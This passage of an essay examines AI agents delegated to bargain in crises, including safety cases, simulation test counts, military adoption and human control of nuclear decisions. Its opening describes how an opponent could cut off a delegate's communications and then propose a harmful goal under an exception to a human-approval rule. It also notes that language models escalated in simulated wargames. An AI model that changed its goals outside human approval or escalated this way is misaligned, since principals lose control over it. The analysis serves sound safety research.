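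The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how forbidding an AI from changing its goals without human approval could backfire. The rule sensibly guards against an AI drifting from its principal's wishes, but if a war left no humans to ask, the rule would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal that could limit further harm. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach anyone. An opponent could try to abuse this exception by cutting off the delegate's communications and then proposing a goal that only looks harmless.

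A mediator's advice, which helped in Cobben and colleagues' stories, is open to similar abuse if the delegate can't check who sent it.

### A safety case for the delegate

A principal has to decide whether the delegate and its protections are good enough to use. In defence and other dangerous industries, organisations often support such decisions with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case is valid.

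A principal in a supply dispute might want its delegate to make a reckless choice in fewer than 5% of crises. If it ran 59 realistic simulated crises and saw no reckless choices, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, it would need 299 runs without a reckless choice. That many runs is practical with software, and is close to the number League and Dawson proposed for their wargame.

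These figures apply only to crises like the simulated ones. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered what models decided. The safety case should therefore specify the model version, instructions, deadline and kinds of opponent it covers, and the principal should repeat the tests when any of these changes. The tests should also include opponents that search for the delegate's weaknesses, because 299 runs without a failure against ordinary opponents provide little evidence about whether it can be exploited.

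Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have not yet agreed on risk thresholds for AI, and that AI companies and some safety organisations have set their own without democratic debate. In a private contract, the principal can reasonably choose the threshold if it bears most of the loss, but a nuclear crisis endangers people who had no say. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also reports the criticism that safety cases can create false confidence, because good ones are very difficult to write and review.

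Military planners need an answer soon. According to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, the US Department of Defense's Thunderforge programme is bringing language-model agents into campaign planning, wargaming and resource allocation, starting with two combatant commands. NATO's revised AI strategy calls for an alliance-wide capability to test and verify such systems.

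Wargames between AI models could mislead these planners even if the models behave safely. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such games are useful for studying the models but cannot replace games with human players, which are meant to reveal how people think in a crisis. If an adversary in AI games usually backs down after a certain threat, a planner learns only how a model plays that adversary. A safety case for this use would need evidence that real leaders react the same way, which is much harder to get than several hundred runs in which the models behave safely.

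### Controls beyond the principal's reach

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. In the simplest case, one organisation governs all of them. In the next, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as in an online marketplace. In the last, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. With each successive case, more of the useful controls are beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent.

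Brinkmanship usually takes place in the second or third setting, because the opponent has its own principal. A company can set floors and caps alone, but it can't make an opponent honour a surrogate goal or prove that it burned its money. A marketplace could provide that enforcement and proof by holding deposits, recording commitments and punishing agents that break the rules. On the open internet there may be nobody to do this, so a principal there should delegate only contests it could withstand losing.

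States are in a similar position, with no authority above them to enforce a promise. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement stops a state from letting an AI advise its leaders or draft its threats during a crisis.

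*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. It points to the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states would also have the most to gain from a threat that nobody can call off. The declarations are still useful if they make it easier to recognise a state breaking the norm, but an opponent in a crisis should treat them as promises, not proof that a human is in charge.

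### The case for delegating

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concedes that delegating military decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach expects the large nuclear states to leave the final decision on using force mostly to humans because they fear losing control. Rautenbach thinks AI tools that support those decisions could in theory correct for human bias, but warns that they could also encourage escalation, given how language models have behaved in simulated nuclear wargames.

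The case for delegating to an AI is stronger outside nuclear crises. Players in the chip-trading experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues gained more with an AI delegate than with an AI adviser they could overrule. A principal can also write the delegate's instructions calmly, before any deadline, and use separate software to enforce limits that a frightened or angry negotiator might ignore. A delegate can also handle thousands of disputes too small to justify hiring a skilled human.

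People are a weak standard of comparison in some respects, since they get tired, panic and try to save face, and human subordinates caused much of the danger in the Cuban crisis. But a person has a life outside the negotiation and usually cares whether disaster happens, which gives some protection against mistakes that nobody thought to test for. An opponent would also find it much harder to rehearse against a particular person than against an AI delegate. A principal could compare the delegate with experienced negotiators by putting both through the same simulated crises, with the same opponents and the same penalty for disaster. Testing people would be slow and expensive, so they would probably play only a few dozen crises, while the delegate could play thousands.
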